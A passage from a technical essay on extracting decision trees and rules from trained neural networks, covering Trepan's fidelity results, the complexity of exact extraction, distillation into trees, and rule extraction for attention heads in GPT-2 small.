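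The confidence levels also apply only to inputs like those Trepan generates, so a leaf could be 99% pure for generated patients but much less pure for real ones.

Someone who has the network's weights and needs certainty about one leaf could turn the path to that leaf into a rule and try to confirm the rule with validity interval analysis.

### Other trees trained on networks

Trepan modifies the tree learner so that it can request more data where needed. Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya (1999), in *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, changed only the data given to the learner. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates in a population, to query the network and find prototypes. They then selected some of these prototypes and gave them to a standard learner such as ID3 or C5.0.

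Krishnan and colleagues reported that this method could produce several different trees from one network, all accurate and easy to understand. It works with any existing tree learner. But the learner has a fixed set of examples, so it can run short of them deep in the tree, as C4.5 does on ordinary data.

ANN-DT, which Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws published in the same year, has the network label new inputs interpolated from the training data. These inputs stay close to real examples, which is another way to avoid impossible combinations. The method also works for networks that predict a number instead of a class. ExTree, which Dancey, McLean and Bandar published in 2004, generates and labels inputs much as Trepan does, but each of its tests uses a single feature. This makes the tree easier to draw and follow, although it may need many tests to replace one m-of-n test.

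Later researchers also used queries to extract rules instead of trees. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks* (2022) describes LRN, an algorithm that queries a network, "seen as a teacher", to find rules such as "if horse and wings, then pegasus". The researchers first convert the data to true-or-false features, and the method allows missing values in the training data.

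## How closely the extracted trees matched their networks

Trepan builds a tree from a sample of a network's answers and does not guarantee that the tree matches the network on other inputs, so the match has to be measured by comparing their predictions on new examples. Craven did this for eight problems in his thesis. Six were classification tasks, and the other two used networks that other researchers had built without planning to extract rules from them.

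### Six classification tasks

| Task | What the network predicts | Examples | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | whether a stretch of bacterial DNA encodes a protein | 20,000 | 64 | 2 |
| Heart | whether a patient has heart disease | 303 | 13 | 2 |
| NETtalk | the stress on a letter in an English word | 5,438 | 7 | 5 |
| Promoters | whether a DNA sequence is a promoter | 468 | 57 | 2 |
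| Telephone | the fault on a local telephone line | 2,686 | 23 | 3 |
| Voting | the party of a member of the US House of Representatives | 435 | 15 | 2 |

Craven chose these tasks because networks predicted more accurately on them than decision trees did. That is reasonable, since those are the cases in which a network is worth using, but the results cannot show how common such tasks are. To make the voting task harder, he also removed the vote on freezing doctors' fees from the data.

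He compared Trepan with two algorithms that learn trees directly from the data. C4.5 tests a single feature at a time. ID2-of-3+, his improved version of an algorithm by Murphy and Pazzani, uses m-of-n tests as Trepan does. If Trepan's only advantage were its m-of-n tests, ID2-of-3+ should do just as well.

Trepan used at least 10,000 inputs to choose each test, ten times as many as in the 1996 paper, and its trees could have up to 31 tests. A tenth of the training data was held back as a validation set for choosing the final tree. On the telephone task, Trepan extracted a tree from a committee of 20 networks instead of a single network.

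The table gives averages from tenfold cross-validation (fourfold for coding). Craven measured accuracy and fidelity on examples that Trepan had not seen. This is a fairer test of fidelity than Towell and Shavlik's, which used the training examples.

| | Coding | Heart | NETtalk | Promoters | Telephone | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: network | 94.1% | 84.5% | 87.2% | 90.6% | 65.3% | 92.2% |
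| Accuracy: C4.5 | 90.4% | 74.6% | 80.9% | 85.0% | 60.7% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy: ID2-of-3+ | 91.9% | 76.2% | 85.3% | 82.7% | 60.4% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy: Trepan | 93.1% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 87.4% | 63.3% | 91.3% |
| Fidelity: Trepan | 94.1% | 96.0% | 91.0% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 96.8% |

(The thesis also gives the voting fidelity as 97.7% in a summary.)

Trepan's trees were less accurate than the networks on every task, significantly so on coding, NETtalk and telephone. But on five of the six tasks they were more accurate than both kinds of tree trained directly on the correct answers, significantly so on coding, heart and telephone. They did better on these tasks even though they learned from the network's answers, which included mistakes.

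The exception was NETtalk, where ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate than Trepan. Its trees averaged 137 tests, compared with 26 for Trepan's. Craven attributed the difference in accuracy largely to the limit on the size of Trepan's trees, whose fidelity on this task kept rising as they grew.

### Agreement that comes from being right

A fidelity of 90% sounds high, but two classifiers that are both usually right will agree most of the time even if neither has anything to do with the other. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a simple formula to allow for this when they compared image-recognition networks with people. If two classifiers have accuracies a and b and their errors are independent, the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong is

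ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

On a task with two classes, two observers give the same answer whenever both are right or both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time and therefore agree on 90.5% of cases. It concludes that raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy.

For voting, the network's accuracy is 0.922 and the tree's is 0.913, so independent errors would give

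0.922 × 0.913 + 0.078 × 0.087 = 0.849,

or about 85% agreement. The observed figure was 96.8%.

The same averages also reveal how many of the network's mistakes the tree repeated. On the heart task, the network was wrong about 15.5% of patients, the tree was wrong about 16.8%, and they disagreed about 4.0%. Adding the two error rates counts the patients that both got wrong twice and those that only one got wrong once. With two classes, the patients that only one got wrong are exactly those on whom they disagreed. Both were therefore wrong about

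(15.5 + 16.8 − 4.0) / 2 = 14.15%

of patients, which is 91% of the network's mistakes. If the errors had been independent, the tree would have repeated only about 17% of them.

| | Coding | Heart | Promoters | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 94.1% | 96.0% | 89.1% | 96.8% |
| Expected fidelity if errors were independent | 88% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| Share of the network's mistakes that the tree repeated | 58% | 91% | 59% | 85% |
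| Expected share if errors were independent | 7% | 17% | 13% | 9% |

The trees tracked their networks, repeating far more of the networks' mistakes on all four tasks than independent classifiers would have. But the fidelity scores are a poor measure of how closely they did so. The coding score is only two points below the heart score, yet the coding trees failed to repeat about two in five of their networks' mistakes, compared with fewer than one in ten for the heart trees.

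This matters to anyone using a tree to find out where a network goes wrong. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a later method, treats fidelity on the network's errors as especially interesting because people often use explanations for debugging.

With more than two classes, two classifiers can both be wrong and still disagree, so the formula gives only an upper limit. If errors were independent, agreement would be between 73% and 75% on NETtalk and between 41% and 54% on telephone. The telephone score of 89.3% is therefore much stronger evidence of a close match than the almost identical score for promoters. The telephone committee was right only 65.3% of the time, so a tree could not reach high agreement with it just by being right.

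Two models may agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, even if neither copied the other, because some examples are harder and models trained on the same data may fail on the same ones. Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks with different architectures made remarkably similar errors. A better baseline for Trepan would be how often the network agreed with a tree trained directly on the data, but Craven reported fidelity only for Trepan's trees.

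For the heart task, his accuracy figures are enough to show that Trepan's trees matched the networks more closely than either kind of directly trained tree. Two classifiers must disagree on at least as large a share of cases as the difference between their accuracies. (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that such a difference also limits how similar their errors can be.) C4.5 was 9.9 points less accurate than the network, so it cannot have agreed with the network on more than 90.1% of patients. The limit for ID2-of-3+ is 91.7%, while Trepan's fidelity was 96.0%. On the other five tasks, the limits are higher than Trepan's fidelity, so the accuracies don't show which trees matched the networks more closely.

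### Two networks built for other purposes

Weigend and colleagues had trained a network to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The network started with 69 features, such as interest rates and stock indices, and pruning during training reduced them to 20. One of its outputs predicted how much the rate would change by the next day. Trepan only had to describe whether this output predicted a rise or a fall.

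The test set covered the last 216 trading days in the data, which ended in January 1994.

| | Accuracy | Tests in tree | Conditions in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the day before | 52.8% | – | – |
| C4.5, all features | 52.8% | 103 | 103 |
| C4.5, the network's 20 features | 54.6% | 53 | 53 |
| ID2-of-3+, all features | 59.3% | 78 | 303 |
| ID2-of-3+, the network's 20 features | 57.4% | 103 | 358 |
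| Trepan | 60.6% | 5 | 14 |
| Network | 61.6% | – | – |

Craven gave the other algorithms the network's 20 features to check whether Trepan had benefited simply from the network's choice of features. This helped C4.5 a little and made ID2-of-3+ slightly worse, so the choice of features doesn't seem to explain Trepan's result.

The abstract of *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, the published article on this case, says the tree was as accurate as the network and more accurate than directly trained trees. In the thesis, the tree was right on two fewer days than the network and three more than the best ID2-of-3+ tree. With so few test days, none of the differences in the table was statistically significant at the 5% level, though the difference in size is much clearer.

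The tree agreed with the network on only about 80% of days. It reached this fidelity with its first test and hardly improved afterwards, which disappointed Craven. But the network was right 61.6% of the time and the tree 60.6%, so they would have agreed on only 52% of days if their errors had been independent. At 80% fidelity, the tree repeated about three quarters of the network's mistakes, a larger share than the promoter trees repeated, even though their fidelity was 89.1%.

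Craven also calculated how much a trader would have earned by following each model's predictions. The tree's profits stayed close to the network's throughout the test period, while the best directly trained tree finished about ten percentage points lower. He suggested that many of the network's predictions were close to zero, and that the tree often disagreed with the network on direction in those cases but agreed when the network predicted a large change.

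The profits are only indirect evidence for this explanation. They depend on how much the exchange rate moved each day, not on how large a move the network predicted, and losses on some days can cancel gains on others.

More direct evidence comes from the second network, which Crites and Barto had trained with Q-learning to control the elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. As a car approached a floor, the network estimated the long-term value of stopping and of continuing, and chose the better action. Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours with passengers travelling only down, recorded 16,623 decisions, and gave them to Trepan as training data. He then tested the tree on new runs with three patterns of traffic.

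| Traffic in the test | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Down only | 89.4% |
| Down and up | 90.8% |
| Down and twice as much up | 91.9% |

The tree had only four tests, with 14 conditions in total, and it matched the network about equally well under traffic that its training data did not include. When Craven plotted the network's estimates for a sample of decisions from the first test, nearly all the disagreements were cases in which the estimates for stopping and continuing were almost equal. Where the estimates clearly favored one action, the tree nearly always chose the same one. He suggested adding a third class, "either", so that the tree could label the close cases.

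These scores are harder to interpret because Craven did not report how often the network chose each action. If it continued 85% of the time, a tree with no tests that always chose "continue" would score 85%. He also tested the tree only on situations that arose while the network was in control. A tree running the elevators itself would reach different situations after its first disagreement with the network, and small differences could accumulate.

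### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of Trepan mattered, Craven changed one at a time and repeated the six classification tasks. He grew each tree to 31 tests and measured its fidelity on the test examples as it grew.

| Change to Trepan | Effect on fidelity |
|---|---|
| Test only one feature at a time | lower on most tasks for the same number of tests, especially promoters |
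| Use one set of feature estimates for the whole tree | almost none |
| Draw inputs uniformly from the whole input space | much lower on heart, NETtalk and telephone |
| Use only the training examples | lower on heart, NETtalk and promoters, about the same on coding and voting, higher on telephone |
| Add a whole level of tests at a time | almost none |

The m-of-n tests made the largest difference on the promoter problem, where a tree with a single m-of-n test matched the network better than much larger trees that tested one feature at a time. However, comparing the trees' sizes by number of tests favours m-of-n tests, because one with a dozen conditions still counts as a single test.

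Two of Trepan's more elaborate features contributed little. The trees were just as faithful without the new estimates of feature frequencies that Trepan makes as a tree grows. Craven concluded that these estimates were either no better than the old ones or not worth having on these tasks. Always expanding the leaf that disagreed most with the network also gave no noticeable advantage over expanding every leaf at the same depth. Its main benefit was that the user could stop at any number of tests instead of only at 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31.

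Generated inputs mattered most where real examples were scarce. On the heart task, each training set had only about 273 patients, so Trepan generated about 97% of the 10,000 inputs it used to choose the first test. Without generated inputs, fidelity often fell as the tree grew. On the coding task, the training sets had about 15,000 examples, so Trepan needed no generated inputs for the first test. Leaving them out entirely made little difference.

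The telephone task showed that generated inputs can also lower fidelity. When Trepan used only the training examples, its fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95%. According to Craven, many of the telephone features depend on one another, so Trepan, which draws each one separately, generated combinations that real telephone lines don't produce. About three quarters of the inputs for the tree's first test were generated, so Trepan used some of the tree's limited number of tests on cases that never occur.

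Drawing inputs uniformly ignores even how common each value is, and it made the trees much worse on this task. Craven proposed generating more realistic inputs with a Bayesian network, which models how features depend on each other.

A user can check for this problem by setting aside some real examples, extracting one tree with generated inputs and one without, and comparing how often each tree agrees with the network on those examples. The user doesn't need to know the correct answers.

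The later paper *NN2Rules* compares its method with what it calls a simple version of Trepan, which learns only from the network's training data. This resembles the version that lowered fidelity on three of Craven's six tasks and raised it on one, so its score is weak evidence of how well the full algorithm would perform.

### MofN and Trepan on the same networks

Craven also compared Trepan with MofN, which extracts rules for each unit. He applied both methods to the same networks, which were trained with soft weight-sharing to suit MofN. To compare the sizes of the extracted descriptions, he converted each tree into rules, one for every path from the root to a leaf. This overstates a tree's size because every rule repeats the test at the root, so he also counted the conditions in the original trees.

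| | NETtalk: MofN | NETtalk: Trepan | Promoters: MofN | Promoters: Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Fidelity | 91.5% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Rules | 17.5 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Conditions, with trees as rules | 662 | 337 | 120 | 218 |
| Conditions, with trees as trees | 662 | 72 | 120 | 120 |

(Elsewhere the thesis gives MofN's conditions on NETtalk as 616, which fits its comparison with ordinary networks better. The difference from Trepan is large either way.)

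The differences in accuracy were not significant, and the difference in fidelity was significant only on promoters. The networks were wrong on 7.9% of the promoter test examples. By the same calculation as before, MofN's rules repeated just over half of these mistakes and Trepan's trees repeated about two thirds. On NETtalk, the main difference was length. Trepan's trees matched the networks about as well as MofN's rules did, with about a ninth as many conditions.

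Craven concluded that Trepan was the better algorithm. The results support this for these two tasks, especially since he had trained the networks in a way that should have helped MofN. But the results don't show that learning from a network's answers is always better than analysing its units, because he tested only one unit-by-unit method and neither task included continuous features. The two methods also give different information, since MofN's rules describe what each hidden unit responds to, while Trepan's trees leave the hidden units out.

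### Counting conditions instead of asking readers

Craven acknowledged that comprehensibility was hard to measure. He assumed that, other things being equal, people find simpler descriptions easier to understand, and cited psychological research to support this. He counted the tests in each tree and the conditions in those tests, treating an m-of-n test as n conditions.

| | Coding | Heart | NETtalk | Promoters | Telephone | Voting |
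|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5: tests | 153.3 | 15.5 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 35.0 | 11.2 |
| C4.5: conditions | 153.3 | 15.5 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 35.0 | 11.2 |
| ID2-of-3+: tests | 63.3 | 13.0 | 137.0 | 13.2 | 215.0 | 7.1 |
| ID2-of-3+: conditions | 344.3 | 37.2 | 258.0 | 41.3 | 475.5 | 14.5 |
| Trepan: tests | 9.0 | 10.7 | 26.2 | 11.7 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Trepan: conditions | 70.5 | 24.4 | 68.8 | 105.5 | 26.3 | 29.7 |

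(One table in the thesis gives 109.9 conditions for ID2-of-3+ on telephone. That is impossible for a tree with 215 tests, so the 475.5 from a later table must be correct.)

Craven argued from these figures that Trepan's trees were generally as comprehensible as directly trained ones. They had fewer conditions than C4.5's trees on coding, NETtalk and telephone, and more on the other three tasks, including 15 times as many on promoters. He explained that the promoter networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 features, so any faithful tree would have to be fairly large.

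The promoter trees in the thesis were larger than those in the 1996 paper, where Craven and Shavlik reported 9.2 tests, 23.8 conditions and a fidelity of 85.7%. The thesis trees had only a few more tests and 3.4 points more fidelity, but more than four times as many conditions. Their accuracy was no better (87.4%, compared with 87.6%). The earlier trees were the better choice for someone who wants an accurate model to read.

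A short tree can still be hard to follow. One of the coding trees printed in the thesis has only two tests. Each test is a list of conditions, and each condition states that a particular codon, a three-letter "word" of DNA, is present or absent. A sequence passes the first test if at least 11 of 13 conditions hold. The second test then checks another 28 conditions, and the tree predicts that the DNA encodes a protein only if fewer than 14 of them hold.

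A biologist would recognise part of the first test, the absence of the codons TAA, TAG and TGA, which mark the end of a protein. But any two of the 13 conditions can fail, so a sequence can contain two of these codons and still pass. The second test compresses about 40 million conjunctive rules into one, but it is hard to say what its 28 conditions have in common.

The printed heart tree is easier to read. Its first test predicts that a patient is healthy if at least four of ten conditions hold. One of the ten is high fasting blood sugar, which few doctors would take as a sign of a healthy heart. A reader cannot tell from the tree whether the network treats it as a sign of health or whether it got into the test because of the inputs Trepan happened to generate.

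*Concept Tree* (2019) modifies Trepan so that each m-of-n test uses features grouped into concepts, which should make it clearer why the conditions belong together. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) includes a study with human participants, for which Craven had used counts as a substitute. Participants who knew something about decision trees received several readable models and answered questions that required working out what each model would do.

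## Why early claims of faithfulness rested on small networks

The trees Trepan extracted matched their networks' answers on about 90% or more of examples. Those networks had a few hundred or a few thousand parameters (weights and biases). The table gives Craven's averages for the six classification tasks.

| Task | Features | Units | Parameters | Standard deviation of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
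| Heart | 13 | 37.5 | 267 | 253 |
| Voting | 15 | 52.0 | 673 | 458 |
| Promoters | 57 | 238.5 | 2,277 | 2,816 |
| NETtalk | 7 | 205.5 | 2,342 | 1,397 |
| Coding | 64 | 105.0 | 2,641 | 0 |
| Telephone (20 networks together) | 23 | 942.0 | 10,839 | 7,159 |

Craven described many of these networks as "quite large", which they were by the standards of rule extraction in 1996. Thrun's robot-arm network, with five inputs, five hidden units and four outputs, has only 54 parameters. The exchange-rate network had 69 inputs, 15 hidden units and three outputs, so it had 1,098 parameters before pruning if each unit was connected to every unit in the layer below. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Mistral AI (October 2026), which is roughly 400 million times as many as a coding network and 97 million times as many as a telephone committee.

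Some of the networks were simpler than the averages suggest. Craven used cross-validation to choose 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40 hidden units for each network. His averages and standard deviations fit exactly if four of the ten heart networks, four of the ten promoter networks and one of the ten NETtalk networks had no hidden units. On a task with two classes, such a network is a single unit, and for heart it would have had 29 parameters. Its weights show which way each feature counts. About a fifth of the single networks therefore lacked hidden units, which let features interact and are the main obstacle to reading a network. The published fidelity scores average over networks with and without hidden units.

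### What small size made possible

Networks with few inputs had few possible examples. The voting task used fifteen yes-or-no votes, which have 2^15 = 32,768 combinations, so anybody could have compared the tree with the network on every possible input. That would have taken fewer queries than growing the tree, since a tree with 31 tests has 63 nodes, and at 10,000 inputs per node Trepan may need around 630,000 queries.

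The other tasks had more possible inputs. If each of NETtalk's seven positions can hold one of 26 letters or a blank, there are about 10 billion combinations, which is manageable for a modern computer. The coding task has 2^64 combinations, about 1.8 × 10^19, which is too many. Text allows far more combinations. GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10^301 possible sequences of 64 tokens.

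The number of features also affects the search for tests and rules. The computation Trepan does at each node grows roughly with the square of the number of possible conditions. The coding task has 128 conditions, since each of 64 codons can be present or absent. A tree that could test for any token at any of 64 positions would have more than three million conditions, so choosing one test would take several hundred million times as much computation.

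The input features used in the 1990s also had names before anyone trained a network on them. A doctor knows what "high fasting blood sugar" means, and a biologist knows what the absence of the codon TAA means, so they can understand a rule's conditions even when the rule is wrong or puzzling. An image network, by contrast, receives the brightness of each pixel. A condition such as "the pixel in row 14, column 9 is dark" is clear, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about what is in the picture. To get readable rules from such a network, a researcher first has to find more meaningful features inside it and then interpret them.

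Finally, the functions that these networks had learned were simple enough for a short tree to approximate. A network's small size doesn't guarantee this. The network mentioned earlier, which predicts y when an odd number of its 20 inputs are on, needs only 20 hidden units. The first comes on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on, and their weights into the output alternate between 1 and −1. With three inputs on, the output receives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it receives 0. This network has 441 parameters, fewer than the average voting network, but a faithful tree with one condition per test would need more than a million leaves.

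Craven expected short trees to be approximate, and his experiments show that a tree of about ten tests could closely match networks trained on a few hundred patient or voting records. They don't show how closely a tree of that size could match a network that had learned something more complicated.

### Three claims about faithfulness

"The tree is faithful to the network" can mean at least three things:

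- The two give the same answers on test data.
- They give the same answers on every possible input.
- The description matches the computation inside the network.

Good evidence for one of these may be poor evidence for another. On the coding task, fidelity was 94.1% on 20,000 examples, and the usual standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. The estimate is therefore precise for sequences like those tested, but the task has about 900 trillion times as many possible inputs as examples. The heart score of 96.0% is less certain even as a measure of agreement on ordinary patients, because it rests on 303 people and has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The tree and the network classified about 12 of those people differently.

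Even a tree that agreed with a network on every input wouldn't show how the network works. One of the networks described earlier had a single hidden unit, and another had ten exact copies of that unit. Both compute the same function, so a tree that matches one exactly also matches the other. A reader couldn't tell from the tree how many hidden units the network had or what removing one would do.

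Conversely, a description can follow a network's structure closely and still give the wrong answers, as "if h1 or h2, then y" did when both hidden units were only partly on.

The table shows what each approach could support.

| Approach | Same answers on test data | Same answers on every input | Match with the internal computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching single units (Subset) | can be measured | only if the search is complete and units are fully on or off | yes, for each unit, on the same conditions |
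| MofN | can be measured | not guaranteed, because it averages weights and drops some | partly, because its rules describe an altered network |
| Validity interval analysis | can be measured | proved wherever a rule applies | no |
| Trepan | can be measured | no, unless the queries cover every input | no |

Unit-by-unit extraction had the most potential, because a complete set of correct rules for every unit would support all three claims. But it also needed the most favourable conditions.

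Most published scores measured only agreement with the network on examples. That is enough to predict what a network will do with the next ordinary patient, but it can't support a claim that a tree has revealed the network's reasoning, even when the tree makes medical sense.

### How hard exact extraction can be

Golea's 1996 paper, *On the Complexity of Rule Extraction from Neural Networks and Network Querying*, showed that rule extraction is NP-hard in many cases. This is a reason for caution, but the result concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to describe.

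A more recent construction by Wurm helps to explain where the difficulty comes from. It turns a logic puzzle into a network of ReLU units. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three parts, and the question is whether any assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies them all. The inputs can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with one input for each letter. The network has three stages:

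1. For each letter, one node is positive only when the input is above 0.5, which stands for "true". Another is positive only when the input is below 0.5.
2. For each clause, a node adds up the three nodes for its parts and limits the result to at most 1. It is positive only if at least one part is.
3. The output adds up the clause nodes and subtracts one less than the number of clauses. It reaches 1 only if every clause node is at 1.

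The rule "the output is always below 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check such rules for every network would also be a fast way to solve every such puzzle.

The same network shows why finding the shortest exact description is hard. Suppose it predicts y when its output reaches 1. The shortest exact description is then "never y" if and only if the puzzle has no solution. A method that always found the shortest exact description quickly would therefore solve the puzzles quickly too.

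These networks can be small. A puzzle with 50 letters and 200 clauses needs 300 nodes in the first two stages. Each node takes three ReLU units, for a total of about 900, which is close to the average for a telephone committee. But known algorithms solve many puzzles of this size easily, and the networks of the 1990s were trained on medical or biological data rather than built from puzzles.

A list of rules can also fail as a whole if the rules contradict each other or don't determine an answer for every input. Wurm showed that, for ReLU networks, checking for either problem is at least as hard as checking whether a single rule holds.

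Researchers at the time knew that theory lagged behind experiment. *The truth is in there* (1997) listed identifying what limits the results of rule extraction as one of the field's main challenges. A year later, Tickle and colleagues, including Golea, called for a consistent theoretical basis for what had until recently been "a disparate collection of empirical results".

Craven's average fidelity scores for six tasks can't separate the effect of network size from other influences. The two smallest sets of networks, for heart and voting, had the two highest scores, and the largest, the telephone committees, had one of the lowest. But the coding networks were larger than the promoter networks and had a fidelity five points higher. The tasks also differed in their number of classes, the accuracy of their networks and how closely their features depended on one another. Using only real examples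 raised the telephone score with no change to the committees. There was also no theory that could predict the fidelity for a new task.

### Agreement where real data fall

One defence of these methods is that people rarely need a tree and a network to agree on every input. A doctor will never see a pregnant man, so it doesn't matter whether the two would give him the same diagnosis. Craven measured fidelity on examples drawn from the real distribution of the data, so that common cases counted for more than rare ones.

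This is a good argument if the user wants a readable substitute for the network and will use it on the same kind of cases. Requiring the tree to agree with the network on every possible input could even make the tree worse for that user, as the telephone task suggests.

The argument is weaker when rare cases matter. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a dangerous combination of symptoms, and the tree gives a different answer from the network for every such patient. This lowers the tree's fidelity by only 0.1 percentage points. A test set of 303 patients has a 74% chance of containing none of them.

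The distribution of inputs can also change. A hospital may start treating older patients, or a new machine may measure blood pressure differently. The elevator tree stayed faithful to its network under new traffic patterns, but this was tested on only one network in one simulator. A public chatbot has no fixed distribution of inputs, since its users can type anything, and some look for inputs that make it fail.

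The defence is less useful to someone who wants to know how a network reaches its answers. Two mechanisms can give the same answers on all ordinary inputs and different ones on unusual inputs, so unusual inputs are often the best way to tell them apart.

### Rules and trees from deeper networks

Later researchers extended both approaches to networks with several hidden layers. DeepRED, which Zilke and colleagues presented in 2016, is a unit-by-unit method. It uses C4.5 to learn a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the activations in the last hidden layer. A test in that tree might be whether unit h2's activation is above 0.3. DeepRED then learns another tree that uses the activations one layer down to predict the result of that test, and continues until every condition refers to the inputs. C4.5 chooses the thresholds from the data, so units don't have to be fully on or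 off.

Each layer makes the substitution longer. Suppose an output rule has three conditions on the second hidden layer, and describing any condition in terms of the layer below takes three rules of three conditions each. Substituting the first hidden layer gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules with nine conditions each. Substituting the inputs turns each of these into 3^9 = 19,683 rules, for a total of 531,441. With one more hidden layer, the total would be about 4 × 10^18. Many of these rules would be contradictory or redundant, and DeepRED removes them as it goes, but it may still have to process a great many to produce a short list. Zilke and colleagues tested it on small networks whose largest inputs were 784-pixel images.

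Aytekin showed in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) that a network of ReLU units can also be written exactly as a tree. Once we know which units are on (have a total above zero), the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum. The tree therefore tests each unit in turn and has a weighted sum at each leaf.

Suppose that a network has two inputs and two hidden units,

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

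and predicts y when 2h1 − h2 is above 0.5. The tree first tests whether x1 + x2 is above 1. If it isn't, h1 is zero and y is false. If it is, the tree tests whether x1 is greater than x2:

- If so, both units are on, and y is true when x1 + 3x2 is above 2.5.
- If not, only h1 is on, and y is true when x1 + x2 is above 1.25.

This tree matches the network's output on every input, and its tests are the hidden units' own thresholds. It supports all three claims about faithfulness, but only because it is the same network written in a different form. Each further unit can double the number of leaves. If one of the coding networks had used ReLUs for its 40 hidden units, its tree could have had up to 2^40 leaves, or about 1.1 trillion, though some combinations of units may be impossible, which would reduce the number. Each test would still be a weighted sum of up to 64 features, which a reader would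 have to interpret much like a neuron.

Teacher-student methods avoid this growth by only approximating the network. Bastani and colleagues' 2017 work on model extraction, which included the study with human readers, used a method close to Trepan but generated new inputs from a mixture of bell curves fitted to the training data. This can preserve some of the relationships between features that Trepan loses by drawing each feature separately.

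They also proved that, as the number of queries grows, the extracted tree approaches the one that the same step-by-step learner would build with unlimited queries. This removes the uncertainty from sampling but doesn't guarantee that the tree will match the model, because even the best tree the learner can build at a given size may be a poor approximation. Their experiments included random forests and a controller that balances a pole on a cart, a task in which four numbers describe the whole situation.

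In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Frosst and Hinton trained soft decision trees on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compared them with a convolutional network, a type designed for images. The trees had eight levels of tests. At each node, an artificial neuron takes the whole image as input and gives a probability of going right instead of left. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits.

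| Model | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.21% |
| Soft tree trained on the correct answers | 94.45% |
| Soft tree trained with the network's predictions | 96.76% |

Learning from the network closed about half of the gap in accuracy, a better version of the result that Trepan's trees achieved on most of their tasks. The tree was less successful as a description of the network. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the network made 79 mistakes and the tree made 324, so the two disagreed on at least 2.45% of images. Even if the tree repeated all of the network's mistakes, about three quarters of the tree's mistakes were on images that the network classified correctly.

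The tree is also harder to read than you might expect from its eight levels. Its 255 tests each have 784 weights and a bias, for a total of about 200,000 parameters. A person can follow an image through eight tests and look at a picture of the weights in each. This is much easier than following the image through the network, but they still have to interpret each picture.

A tree's inability to represent what a convolutional network computes may help explain the mismatch, but it can't be the only difficulty. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton and colleagues (2021) used students that were also neural networks, some with exactly the same architecture as their teachers. Such a student can match its teacher perfectly by having the same weights. Yet even accurate students often disagreed with their teachers on a surprisingly large share of test images.

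Stanton and colleagues attributed much of the problem to optimisation, because training failed to find the matching weights even though they existed. They also found that a student that agreed more closely with its teacher was not always more accurate, which is similar to Zhou's point about extracted rules. Researchers extracting rules therefore need to measure agreement separately rather than infer it from a shared set of training labels, whatever the student could represent in principle.

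### Rules for attention in a transformer

Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, pose a further problem for rule extraction. According to *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), rule extraction had some success with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. These networks can be described in terms of finite-state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states. Attention layers allow patterns that don't fit this form.

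An attention layer lets the network use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Each of the layer's several attention heads gives every available token a weight and adds up the tokens' weighted contributions. The weights sum to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Friedman and colleagues extracted rules for the heads in GPT-2 small.

They wrote the rules in terms of features found by sparse autoencoders rather than individual units. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. A feature might be active for the word "If" or for the end of a web address. Each rule specifies which features in the input make a particular feature of the head's output active.

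Two numbers, both calculated from the network's weights, determine the rules for an output feature u:

value score of k = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attention score of q and k = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

Here d_q and d_k are the directions that represent input features q and k, and W_V, W_Q and W_K are matrices that the model learned in training. The value score shows how much k raises or lowers the output feature once the head attends to it. The attention score shows how strongly a token with feature q attends to a token with feature k. Friedman and colleagues looked for three kinds of rule:

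- A skip-gram rule activates the output feature when k appears somewhere before q. One feature in the first layer responds mostly to "If" followed later by "then".
- An absence rule suppresses the output feature when a distractor appears. A feature for web addresses ending in "com" is less active if the word "twitter" is in the text.
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature tends to be more active when the word "games" occurs several times.

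All three can come from the same competition for attention. Suppose a helpful token has a weight of 3, each distractor has 4, and the remaining tokens have 1 in total, before the head scales the weights to sum to 1. Their value scores are 1, −0.5 and 0, respectively. With the helpful token alone, the output is 3/4 = 0.75. Adding one distractor reduces it to (3 − 2)/8 = 0.125. With two distractors it is (3 − 4)/12, which is negative, so the feature is off. Adding a second helpful token would turn it back on, since (6 − 4)/15 is positive.

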